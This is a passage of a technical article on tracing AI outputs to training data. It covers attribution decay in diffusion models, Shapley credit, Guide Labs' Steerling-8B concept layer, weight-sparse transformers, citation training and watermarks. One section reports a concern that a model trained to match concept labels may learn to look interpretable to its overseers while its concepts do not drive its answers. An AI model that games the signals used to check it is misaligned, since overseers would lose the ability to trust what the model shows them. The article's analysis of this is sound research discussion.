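| Models see each image more often when there are fewer images | The same number of passes through 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
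| Prompts might prevent the decay | Text prompts with 712 to 162,770 faces, and class labels with 256 to 8,192 digits |

The radius fell significantly in every test, by both measures of distance. In the test with 96 groups, each removal took away about 1% of the data, which is two or three images out of 256 but 85 out of 8,192. Removing 85 images from the larger set changed the pictures less than removing two or three from the smaller one.

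The most serious objection to the ensemble results is that switching off half of an ensemble can change a picture even if the removed unit was unimportant. This effect is probably larger with little data, because parts trained on small, different sets disagree more. The ensembles may therefore exaggerate how steeply the influence of a single unit declines. Models trained from scratch don't have this problem, and their pictures also became less sensitive to removals as the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 digits. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with tens of thousands of images, which would require tens of thousands of training runs.

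### Pictures that no removal changed

Tiny variations in colour make it almost impossible for two versions of an ordinary picture to be identical, so Dai and Gifford looked for a radius of exactly zero by training an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white. They generated 3,731 pictures, and in 14 of them no pixel changed in any version.

In the 2024 version of their work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford divided 59,984 images at random into 190 groups of about 316 and removed one group at a time. Fourteen pictures stayed identical in all 190 versions. Exact duplicates had already been deleted from the data, so identical copies can't explain the result. Fourteen is only 0.4% of the pictures, but the test is strict, since a picture fails if one pixel changes in any version. The result shows that such outputs exist, at least for simple images, but it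 is little guide to how common they are in other models.

### How often the nearest match is wrong

If single units matter less, the training image that most resembles an output should also become less reliable evidence of what caused it. Dai and Gifford test this by matching a generated picture to its nearest training image, removing the unit that contains that image, and generating the picture again. If the new version still matches the removed unit best, the first match was wrong, because the model can't have used data it wasn't trained on.

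Some matches change only because switching off parts of the ensemble alters the picture slightly. To correct for this, they repeat the test with randomly chosen units that were not the match. The false attribution rate is

p₁ / p₂

where p₁ is the share of matches that survive removal of the matched unit, and p₂ is the share that survive removal of a random one. If 60% survive in the first case and 80% in the second, the rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The calculation assumes that these accidental changes are about equally common among right and wrong matches.

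One picture from the model trained on 1,336 artworks was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a clearly different picture. With 50,000 artworks, removing the matched artist could leave the picture almost unchanged, as it did with the Thomas Jones landscape. Across the 24 ensembles, false attribution rates were higher with more training data. In two further series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set, though at a different speed in each.

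A training image can also be a plausible match for an output without having much influence on it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (September 2026) compares several methods on a generated picture of skateboarding. All of them, including encoders that only compare how images look, ranked skateboarding photographs highest. But removing the images those encoders chose had a relatively weak effect on the models' outputs.

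However, Dai and Gifford's measure can count a match as false even when the output came from the matched photograph. For example, a training set might contain the same photograph twice, under two photographers' names, and the model might reproduce it. After one copy is removed, the model can still reproduce the photograph from the other, and the output will still match the removed copy perfectly. The test would count this match as false.

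### Redundancy in the training data

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because large training sets are redundant. The features a model uses, such as the shape of a nose or the way light falls on water, occur in many images by many people. A model trained without one source still learns these features from the others.

Independent experiments support this. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes two models trained on non-overlapping sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs. Starting from the same noise, they generated nearly identical pictures, which were closer to each other than to any image in either training set. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reproduced the experiment with faces. If two models with no shared training images make the same picture, neither training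 set was necessary for it, so no single image was either.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It reports the same agreement between models trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces, even when their architectures differ. A much simpler linear model also produces a rough version of the same faces. The linear model learns only the average image and how the pixels vary together, and in a large set one image barely affects either. If a pixel has an average brightness of 0.5 across the set and a brightness of 1 in one image, removing that image shifts the average by about 0.002 in a set of 256 images and by about 0.000003 in a set of 162,770.

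*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) finds that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces give similar results when they start from heavy noise, but different results when they start from images with only a little noise. Particular training images may therefore affect fine detail more than the overall picture.

Shared noise also accounts for some of the agreement. Many diffusion models add fresh random noise at each step of generation. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), models trained on separate sets of only 500 images made very similar pictures when they received the same noise sequence, and pictures with no similarity when the sequences differed. Dai and Gifford also reuse the noise, as a fair comparison requires. This may make all their radii smaller, but it doesn't explain why the radius shrinks with more data, because they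 reuse the noise for training sets of every size.

### When two sources are each enough

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to a piece of data if removing that piece doesn't change the output. If that holds for every piece, the same goes for attributing the output to any one of them. Gifford raises the possibility that outputs have "nothing to do with any individual piece of training data". Gizmodo went further in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, reporting that it is impossible to draw a causal link between an output and even an artist's whole body of work.

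The experiments support a narrower conclusion. Dai and Gifford count an output as attributable to a unit if the model would have produced something different without that unit. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who developed a similar theory of causation in 1973. Such theories have a well-known difficulty with overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. For example, two children might throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it doesn't follow that neither child broke it.

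The two biographies of Marie Curie raise the same problem. Suppose that they are identical and that the model learned where she was born only from them. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the model can still learn the city from the other. With a hundred identical biographies, a researcher could remove any 99 without changing the answer. In both cases the answer depends on the biographies as a group, even though no single one was necessary.

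Murata and colleagues observed this in an image model. They added near-duplicates of two invented characters to their nine sources, so that each of these characters had two sources. The model could still draw a character after they removed either of its sources, but not after they removed both. Removing one source also worsened the model's fit to a picture it had already generated by less than half as much as removing both.

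Dai accepts a version of this point, saying in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, an Art Newspaper column by Yavuz (2026), that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew their work. Yavuz also asks whether a model could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if all of Hockney's work were removed from its training data. Dai calls such cases speculative but says that traces of the painting elsewhere in the data might be enough. These could include parodies and photographs of the painting. They exist only because Hockney painted the original, so removing only his own work from the data would be a poor test of whether the imitation depends on the painting.

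### Removing groups

Dai and Gifford say their study doesn't rule out attribution to groups of images. They note that the whole training set, treated as one unit, is always responsible for the output. There must be a smallest group, between one image and the whole set, whose removal changes a given output, though there may be several such groups.

Sometimes that group is very broad. *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching* (2026) studies flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the direction that leads from noise to an image. Models trained on two random halves of a collection of faces produced very similar pictures. The researchers then split the collection by sex. A model trained on one sex still drew faces of that sex much as before, but it drew a different person where it would have drawn someone of the other sex. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in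 Latent Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) removed up to 75% of ImageNet without reducing picture quality. The mix of images apparently matters more than their number.

Smaller groups are harder to test. Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, sorted 28,000 faces into 12 clusters of similar images. They retrained the model without each cluster, using five random seeds each time, and looked for the cluster whose absence changed a generated face the most. Retraining with two different seeds gave the same cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Against the average over the five seeds, the best attribution method picked the right cluster for 52% of faces.

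That is well above chance, but removing the most influential cluster moved a face by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.58 for a random cluster. Much of the movement therefore probably came from the new seeds rather than the missing faces. The best method simply chose the cluster whose average embedding was closest to the generated face. Similarity may therefore be a better guide to influential groups than to influential images, though this test covers only one collection of faces.

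Finding the right group is difficult because there are so many possible groups. The 2,108 artists in Dai and Gifford's largest set of artworks form about 2.2 million pairs and 1.6 billion groups of three. Adding up the effects of single artists doesn't help when they can replace one another, because removing either one alone may have no effect even if removing both does. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) cites earlier work in which such sums were often further from the true effect for larger groups.

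### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value is a way of sharing credit that takes every possible group into account. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of a coalition among its members. To apply it to training data, imagine adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and retraining after each addition. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution at the moment it joins. As a formula, the value of source i among n sources is

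φᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the result of training on group S alone, and |S| is the number of sources in it. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

For the two identical biographies, let v be 1 if the model answers "Warsaw" and 0 otherwise. Whichever biography comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5. With a hundred identical biographies, each gets 0.01. The values always add up to the total effect, here 1. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) considers this an advantage for dividing a payment.

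The method also handles sources with different roles. Suppose a picture succeeds only if the model knows a certain character and has learned a suitable style from at least one of two artists, A and B. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Source that makes the picture possible |
|---|---|
| Character, A, B | A |
| Character, B, A | B |
| A, character, B | Character |
| B, character, A | Character |
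| A, B, character | Character |
| B, A, character | Character |

The character gets 4/6 of the credit and each artist gets 1/6. Leave-one-out would give the artists nothing, because each can replace the other.

Murata and colleagues calculated a version of these values for 238 generated pictures, each combining two artists' styles and a character. When their software gave both artists equal weight, the artists received equal credit on average. When it gave more weight to the artist who better suited the prompt, that artist received more credit. Equal weights also weakened the artists' styles. A source's credit therefore depends on how the developers combine the sources as well as on what it contributed to training.

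Exact Shapley values require a model for every possible group of sources, which is 2ⁿ models for n sources. That is 8 models for three sources, about a million for twenty, and a 635-digit number for 2,108 artists. Murata and colleagues avoid retraining by storing parts that can be recombined in any selection, but they still have to evaluate each selection. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* instead reduces the computation by shrinking the model and fine-tuning it for each group, so its results are estimates.

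Even exact Shapley values depend on what counts as one source, which someone has to decide before the calculation begins. If the owner of one of two identical biographies submits it twice under different names, there are three identical sources and the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The Shapley value is a reasonable rule for sharing credit, but it can't identify which of two identical documents the model learned from, and there may be no correct answer.

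### Memorized pictures, larger models and text

Some outputs can be exceptions to the average radius. Dai and Gifford point out that a model trained on vast amounts of data can still occasionally produce an attributable picture, as the rare near-copies of training images suggest. Many of these images had duplicates in the training data, so the unit of attribution would have to include every copy. For the same reason, Dai and Gifford expect that removing duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute, even though doing so usually reduces memorization.

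They also propose that developers generate pictures from an ensemble until one has a small enough radius, which would guarantee that no single unit was necessary to produce it. But a picture copied from a photograph that appears many times under different names could pass this test.

Commercial image models train on up to about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as Dai and Gifford used for their largest ensemble. In 2024, Dai and Gifford extended their curve to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. They now describe attribution to a single unit as practically impossible for current diffusion models. This is plausible for a generic landscape or an anonymous face, since thousands of other sources can substitute for the one removed. It is less convincing for a prompt that names a little-known painter, because the model may be able to learn the style only from that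 painter's work. When Murata and colleagues removed the only source for a named character, their model stopped producing the character. That model had only nine sources, but a larger one would also have no substitute for a unique source.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found that different versions of Stable Diffusion produce similar pictures from the same noise, which is weak evidence that the stability extends to large models. But those versions were trained on the same huge collection, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when data is missing. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated Dai and Gifford's ensemble experiment.

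MIT describes attribution decay in language models as an open question. Dai and Gifford expect it there too, because they think the redundancy comes from the data rather than the type of model. If they are right, the total amount of text should matter less than how often the relevant information is repeated. Curie's birthplace appears in so many documents that removing any one of them would probably not change a model's answer. The name of a village schoolteacher might appear in only one, and a correct answer could depend on that document even in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

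## Models designed to be interpretable

An ablatable model lets developers remove data, but each part's computation is as hard to explain as any other network's. Developers can instead leave the data mixed together in shared parameters and try to make the computation easier to read. They add a concept layer, train its variables to match named human concepts, and pass every prediction through it.

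The main example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace each token of its output to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The links to concepts come from the model's design, but a separate similarity search produces the links to training data, which are much weaker evidence of where an output came from.

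### Labelling the training text

Training a model on named concepts requires text labelled with those concepts, and no suitable collection existed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes how Guide Labs made one. They split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, or chunks, and had a language model describe each chunk with free-form tags such as "fishing-techniques", which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

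To check that the names meant something to people, they showed annotators only the words most typical of a concept's chunks. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases and found 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72.

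The names therefore seem good, but they are matched to the text less precisely. A language model rated the relevance of the predicted concepts to new chunks at an average of 2.94 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues counted a 2 as a success, although their scoring guide defines it as a weak or tangential connection. Steerling learned its concepts from these labels.

### Splitting an output score

Like other language models, Steerling ends its computation with a vector h, from which it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores to probabilities. If one token's score is higher than another's by x, it is eˣ times as likely. The concept layer divides h into three parts:

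h = k + u + r

The known part, k, comes from the 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has a direction, and the layer multiplies it by an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The unknown part, u, works the same way but uses about 101,000 further concepts that the model finds for itself, without labels. The residual, r, is whatever remains of h. Since a token's score is the dot product of h with that token's weights w, the score splits in the same way:

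score = k·w + u·w + r·w

The known part splits further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the model is completing "Marie Curie was born in the city of" and the contributions are as follows:

| Part | Score for "Warsaw" | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: Polish cities | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Known: scientists' biographies | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Known: French universities | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| All unknown concepts | 2.2 | 1.7 |
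| Residual | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 5.5 |

"Warsaw" scores 1.5 higher than "Paris", which makes it about 4.5 times as likely. Subtracting only the contribution of "Polish cities" changes the scores to 3.4 for "Warsaw" and 6.4 for "Paris", which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely. The concept "scientists' biographies" adds more to the score for "Warsaw" than the residual does, but it adds the same amount to the score for "Paris", so it has no effect on the choice between them.

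The split is exact because the residual r is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts would add up to h even if the known part were random. In the finished model, the concept layer passes on the same h it received. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the residual could account for most of h, which would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They therefore randomly drop some of the residual during training, and train the unknown part to reconstruct whatever the labelled concepts miss.

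They measure the result by taking the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a score and calculating the share from the known and unknown parts. In the example, the known concepts add 4.3 to the score for "Warsaw", so the share is (4.3 + 2.2) / 7.0, or 93%. Steerling's average was 88%. This figure includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts with human labels. The share can also be high when the known and unknown parts cancel each other out. If the known part added 10 to a score, the unknown part subtracted 10 and the residual added 1, the share would be 95%, even though the entire net score came from the residual.

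### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of finished models are unreliable because nothing in ordinary training makes them valid. They call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training procedure ensures five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
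- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output score will change when someone alters a variable.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for those alterations.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition leaves the tolerance and the minimum share open, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on the numbers its developers choose.

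In the Curie example, the split predicts the effect of removing "Polish cities" exactly, because the last step only adds things up. This holds for changes made at that step, with the residual held fixed. But to steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs also adds the concept's direction in earlier layers, and the table can't predict how the remaining layers will process it.

Guide Labs chose a diffusion model for text so that tests of a prompt token's influence would be valid, meaning that they use inputs like those seen in training. The model learns to fill in random tokens hidden by a mask, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens that start fully masked. To find out whether "Curie" mattered in a prompt, a researcher can replace it with the mask, which was common in training, whereas a sentence with the word missing may be unlike anything in the training data. However, Steerling's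 actual scores for prompt tokens come from averaging gradients along a path from the mask to the real token. The points in between are blends of the two that never occurred in training, so the scores only partly meet the condition for validity.

### Costs and performance

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main stage, covering 1.2 trillion, took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters. Because the number of concepts is fixed, this share would fall below 1% in the largest models. The company also had to label the corpus with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which probably took about another 2% of the training computation.

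Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the average scores on seven tests for the base models, and on six tests after further training to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
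| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11% below the other models' average, which is respectable given that it used less computation. After instruction training, the gap was about 26%. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so neither figure measures how much interpretability itself lowers performance. All of them are small models from 2023 to 2025, far behind the best models of December 2026.

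The scaling experiments provide a fairer comparison. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer on the same data, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. For next-token models, each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, it lowered the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

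Madsen and colleagues explain this by the size of the full set of concepts. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and a smaller share in larger ones, so it holds larger models back less. This explanation is more likely than the face-value reading, that models with concepts eventually overtake the others. The results suggest that the disadvantage of using concepts doesn't increase with scale, but they don't show how large it is at 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues say that the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of computation, but the small models cover only about a fiftyfold range. Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of them and has no matching model without concepts.

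In the small models, the measures of interpretability improved with more computation. The share of the score from known and unknown concepts rose, and the tokens each concept favoured matched its name better. For Steerling, a language model rated this match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

Guide Labs ran all of these tests itself. As of December 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have published an evaluation of Steerling's explanations, although anyone can download the model.

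### The search for training data

In March 2026, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) claimed that its results trace the model's behaviour to "specific training influences". An update that month to Adebayo's *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), an essay by the company's chief executive, advertises "full training data traceability". The technical report is more careful. In it, Madsen and colleagues, who include Adebayo, write under the heading "Similarity not causation" that they do not claim training influence. They describe the method as a search for training text that resembles the output:

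1. Before anyone uses the model, a separate encoder turns each of the 11 billion training chunks into a vector of 1,024 numbers. This is the encoder that Guide Labs used for labelling. The software compresses the vectors and stores them in an index of about 808 gigabytes.
2. After Steerling generates an answer, the software splits it into chunks and runs each one through the model again. It averages the vectors for the chunk's tokens into a single vector of 4,096 numbers.
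3. A small translator network converts this vector into 1,024 numbers. Guide Labs trained the translator to predict the vector that the separate encoder would produce for the same text.
4. The software returns the training chunks whose stored vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the result.

If the translator worked perfectly, Guide Labs could skip the second and third steps and put the answer directly into the encoder. Anyone with the index could do the same with an answer from ChatGPT. The search therefore largely measures similarity as a separate encoder represents it, and doesn't require the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues say that such a search reflects the model's own representation when the encoder feeds into the model's predictions, but the encoder in their system doesn't.

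They tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks that were already in it. The right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the vectors does little harm to the search, but it doesn't test whether the retrieved text influenced an answer.

The matches in Guide Labs' own examples can be loose. For the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th US president, the post shows a page about Abraham Lincoln. For the start of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, it shows a page about disproving statements with counterexamples. These pages are on related subjects but don't support what the model wrote. The similarity scores also aren't evidence that the model learned from these pages.

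### What would show causal influence

The direct test would be to retrain Steerling without the retrieved chunks and their near-copies, using several seeds, and check whether the answer changes more than it does when the same number of random chunks are removed. This would be expensive at full size, since the main stage of Steerling's training took about 161,000 GPU-hours. But the largest of the small models with a concept layer used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, or roughly 650 GPU-hours at the same efficiency. A company that trained dozens of small models to study scaling could probably afford to run the test at that size.

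Training the finished model for one extra step on the retrieved chunks, as Chang and colleagues did with their passages, would take less compute but be a less direct test. Outsiders could try this, but they would have to write their own training code, because Guide Labs released only the code for running the model.

Madsen and colleagues rule out influence functions because inverting the Hessian is intractable for a model the size of theirs. That is true of the exact calculation, but Grosse and colleagues had already used an approximation on a model more than six times as large. Guide Labs could also limit the computation by scoring only the chunks that its search retrieves.

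### What a concept's name leaves out

An exact split can mislead if the names are wrong or incomplete. Concept leakage occurs when a variable carries information that its description doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its activation might be 0.9 in passages about men's teams and 0.6 in passages about women's teams. Both values indicate sports, but the model could use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". The explanation would then give the right number for "sports" but leave out the role of gender.

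Training naturally produces leakage because extra information in a variable can improve the model's predictions. To discourage it, Guide Labs often replaced the model's activations with the correct labels early in training. A label is either 1 or 0, so it can't carry extra information the way a difference between 0.9 and 0.6 can. But labels aren't available when people use the model, so the company phased out the replacements. By the end of the second stage of training, the model relied entirely on its own activations, without this protection against leakage.

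The known and unknown parts can also overlap. If both encode gender, removing the named concept leaves the information in the unknown part. Guide Labs penalised overlap during training, but its measure of overlap still rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. Guide Labs reported no direct test for leakage within a named concept. A researcher could test for it by checking whether the activation of "sports" predicts gender among passages with the same label, and whether changing that activation alters the model's pronouns.

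### Whether the concepts affect the answer

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises a different concern. Guide Labs trains the model's activations to match the labels, so the model may learn to look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to check it. The concern has some merit, since the residual makes up for any error in the other two parts and the final scores stay the same.

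Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from a trained model had only a small effect on several standard tests. This is the best evidence that the model does not rely heavily on the residual, since the known and unknown parts together must contain most of what it needs for those tasks. But when the company trained small models without a residual, they performed worse by enough that it decided to keep one.

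Editing the concepts also changes what the model writes. In one experiment, Guide Labs suppressed concepts associated with harmful answers, or copied in the activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 80% to 29%. Such edits are useful for controlling a model, but copying in the activations from a refusal would probably produce a refusal whether or not the original activations explained the harmful answer.

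Steering towards a chosen concept worked less well at first. After the main stage of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. Guide Labs then trained the model to activate a concept when someone adds its direction, and to favour words associated with it. Steering scores improved, but because the model was trained to respond this way, they are weaker evidence that the concepts normally work as their names suggest.

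### The layers below

The concept layer comes after all the others, so the split explains how the final vector becomes scores but not how the earlier layers produced that vector. A model might activate "Polish cities" because it had learned a fact about Curie, or because the prompt contained a Polish-sounding name, and the contribution could be 3.6 in both cases. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say that inherent interpretability applies to particular questions about a model, not to every neuron.

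Sparse autoencoders can find different features when only the random seed changes. Steerling's named concepts address this problem well because they are fixed before training, so two versions of the model would share them. The two versions could still use these concepts differently. For example, one might produce "Warsaw" mainly through "Polish cities", and the other mainly through its unknown concepts.

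### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the earlier layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights, the parameters that connect one neuron to another, were zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made it practical to follow a computation from beginning to end.

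One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers deleted as much of the network as they could without losing this ability, then examined what remained. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later attention layer used the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copied the second neuron's signal to the place where the closing mark belonged. Across the tasks they tried, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

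This explains a behaviour much more fully than Steerling does, but the behaviour is far simpler. Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The design also doesn't record which training data produced a circuit. As with any other circuit, a researcher would still need the training data to find out which Python files taught the model to match quotation marks. Influence functions might be easier to compute for the smaller circuit, because it has fewer parameters.

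## Models that learn source labels or look up their sources

Without changing a model's network much, developers can also try to record which documents it learned something from. They can label the training data so that the model learns to reproduce a source's label along with its content, or they can keep the sources in a store that the model searches as it writes.

### Training a model to cite its documents

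In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and taught a model to cite it. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document. An identifier such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" combined the first letters of the surnames in the document.

They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the correct identifier with each answer. They tested it on questions about the other half, restricting its citations to identifiers that existed.

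Where the identifier appeared mattered a lot. When it appeared once, at the end of each document, the model learned to predict it from the whole document and did badly on questions about a single fact. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of its correct answers, far above chance with 100,000 documents. With random eight-digit identifiers, which give no hint of the content, the figure was 39.8%.

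Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. As a compromise, Khalifa and colleagues included the identifier once and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

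The method hardly helped on real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) appended titles as identifiers to the documents in a 390-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents. To improve on this, they had other language models write questions and answers about the documents. Some questions named a title and asked what the document said. Others required an answer that combined several documents and cited their titles. This method, Active Indexing, added about seven times as much text as the original collection contained.

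The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Source of the questions | No training on the collection | Titles appended | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if another model judged that the cited document supported the claim. For the other two, the citation had to name the document the question was based on. GPT-4.1, citing from memory after seeing three examples, scored 23% on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers, though the researchers couldn't restrict its citations to real titles.

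About seven in ten citations were still wrong after Active Indexing, too many for a reader who wants to check a fact. More training text may help, but it has to be varied. In a test with only the invented documents, precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the original. Training on the same documents for longer raised the model's accuracy at naming a complete document from 27% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active Indexing scored 95% and 54% on these two tasks.

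### Whether a recalled label identifies a cause

A model may learn a fact from one document and later learn to cite a different document that supports it, because it learns the fact separately from the link between the fact and a title.

This could hardly happen in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, where the people were invented and each fact was in only one document, so a correct citation had to name the document from which the model learned the fact. In real collections, the model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages before it saw the labelled one. The Wikipedia results suggest this, since a fifth of the citations were correct without any training on the labelled collection. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to titles the model had already memorized, and partly to how easy it is to guess that a fact about a person comes from the article with that person's name.

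They also tested whether Active Indexing merely taught the model to guess titles. About 40% of its citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the statement more closely than the right one did, so the model had learned real links between facts and documents. But these links don't show that its answers depended on the documents. The model answered 24.2% of the questions about invented documents correctly without training on them, and 31.9% after Active Indexing, so it may have been able to guess many of its correct answers anyway.

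With the extra questions, most of the text that links each fact to its title comes from another language model, so deleting only the original document might change neither the answer nor the citation. A leave-one-out test would also have to remove all text generated from that document. Neither team's accuracy figures come from such a test, so for real text a recalled label is at best evidence that the source supports the answer.

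### Hiding a mark in an artist's images

An image can carry its source label as an invisible pattern. In *ProMark*, Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024) divided training images into groups, for example by artist or style, and assigned each group a 160-bit string. A watermarking tool turned each string into a faint pattern, which they added to every image in the group. They trained a diffusion model on the marked images, with an extra loss term that penalized it for failing to reproduce the right mark.

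To attribute a new picture, a decoder reads 160 bits from it and chooses the group whose string matches best. An unrelated string would match about 80 bits by chance, so if 150 bits match one painter's string, the mark is almost certainly hers.

In a test with 1,000 kinds of object, the decoder identified the requested kind for 87% of new pictures, compared with 50% for the best method based on similarity. With 65,536 groups of stock images, and only 24 images per group, it was right 82% of the time. These tests used marks at 30% strength, because full-strength marks left visible bubbles. Even the weaker marks lowered image quality, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance by a third, from 13.3 to 17.6, though Asnani and colleagues call this loss negligible.

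They describe the method as causal because the model can learn a mark only from training, whereas a similarity search can match a picture to an image that the model never saw. That is a real advantage, but the mark and the picture can depend on different things. Without the extra loss, accuracy fell from 100% to 2% in one test. The model evidently doesn't learn the marks automatically when it learns from an image, and has to learn which mark goes with which kind of picture as an additional task.

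In another experiment, Asnani and colleagues added noise to photographs that the model had not trained on and had the model reconstruct them. The reconstructions carried the right mark for the object 94.3% of the time when the photograph had no mark, and 94.0% when it had the mark of a different object. They use this to show that the model adds the mark itself instead of copying it from the input. It also shows that the mark depends on the kind of picture, which this model received as a label, and gives little information about which training images the picture needed.

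If a developer retrained such a model without one painter's work, her mark would disappear from every output, because no other images carried it. But the pictures themselves might depend so little on her work that they would hardly change, as Dai and Gifford found for most artists in a large collection.

The successors to ProMark are easier to adopt but less directly tied to the training data. *CustomMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing image model so that modified prompts produce marked pictures, and it can add new artists without starting again. Its accuracy is about 92%, according to its supplementary results. *TokenTrace* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) slightly alters both the starting noise and the part of the prompt that names an artist or object. A decoder then checks for each name's mark separately. It was right for 91.7% of pictures in 23 painting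 styles and 90.4% of pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, but only 81.6% of pictures that combined four marked concepts.

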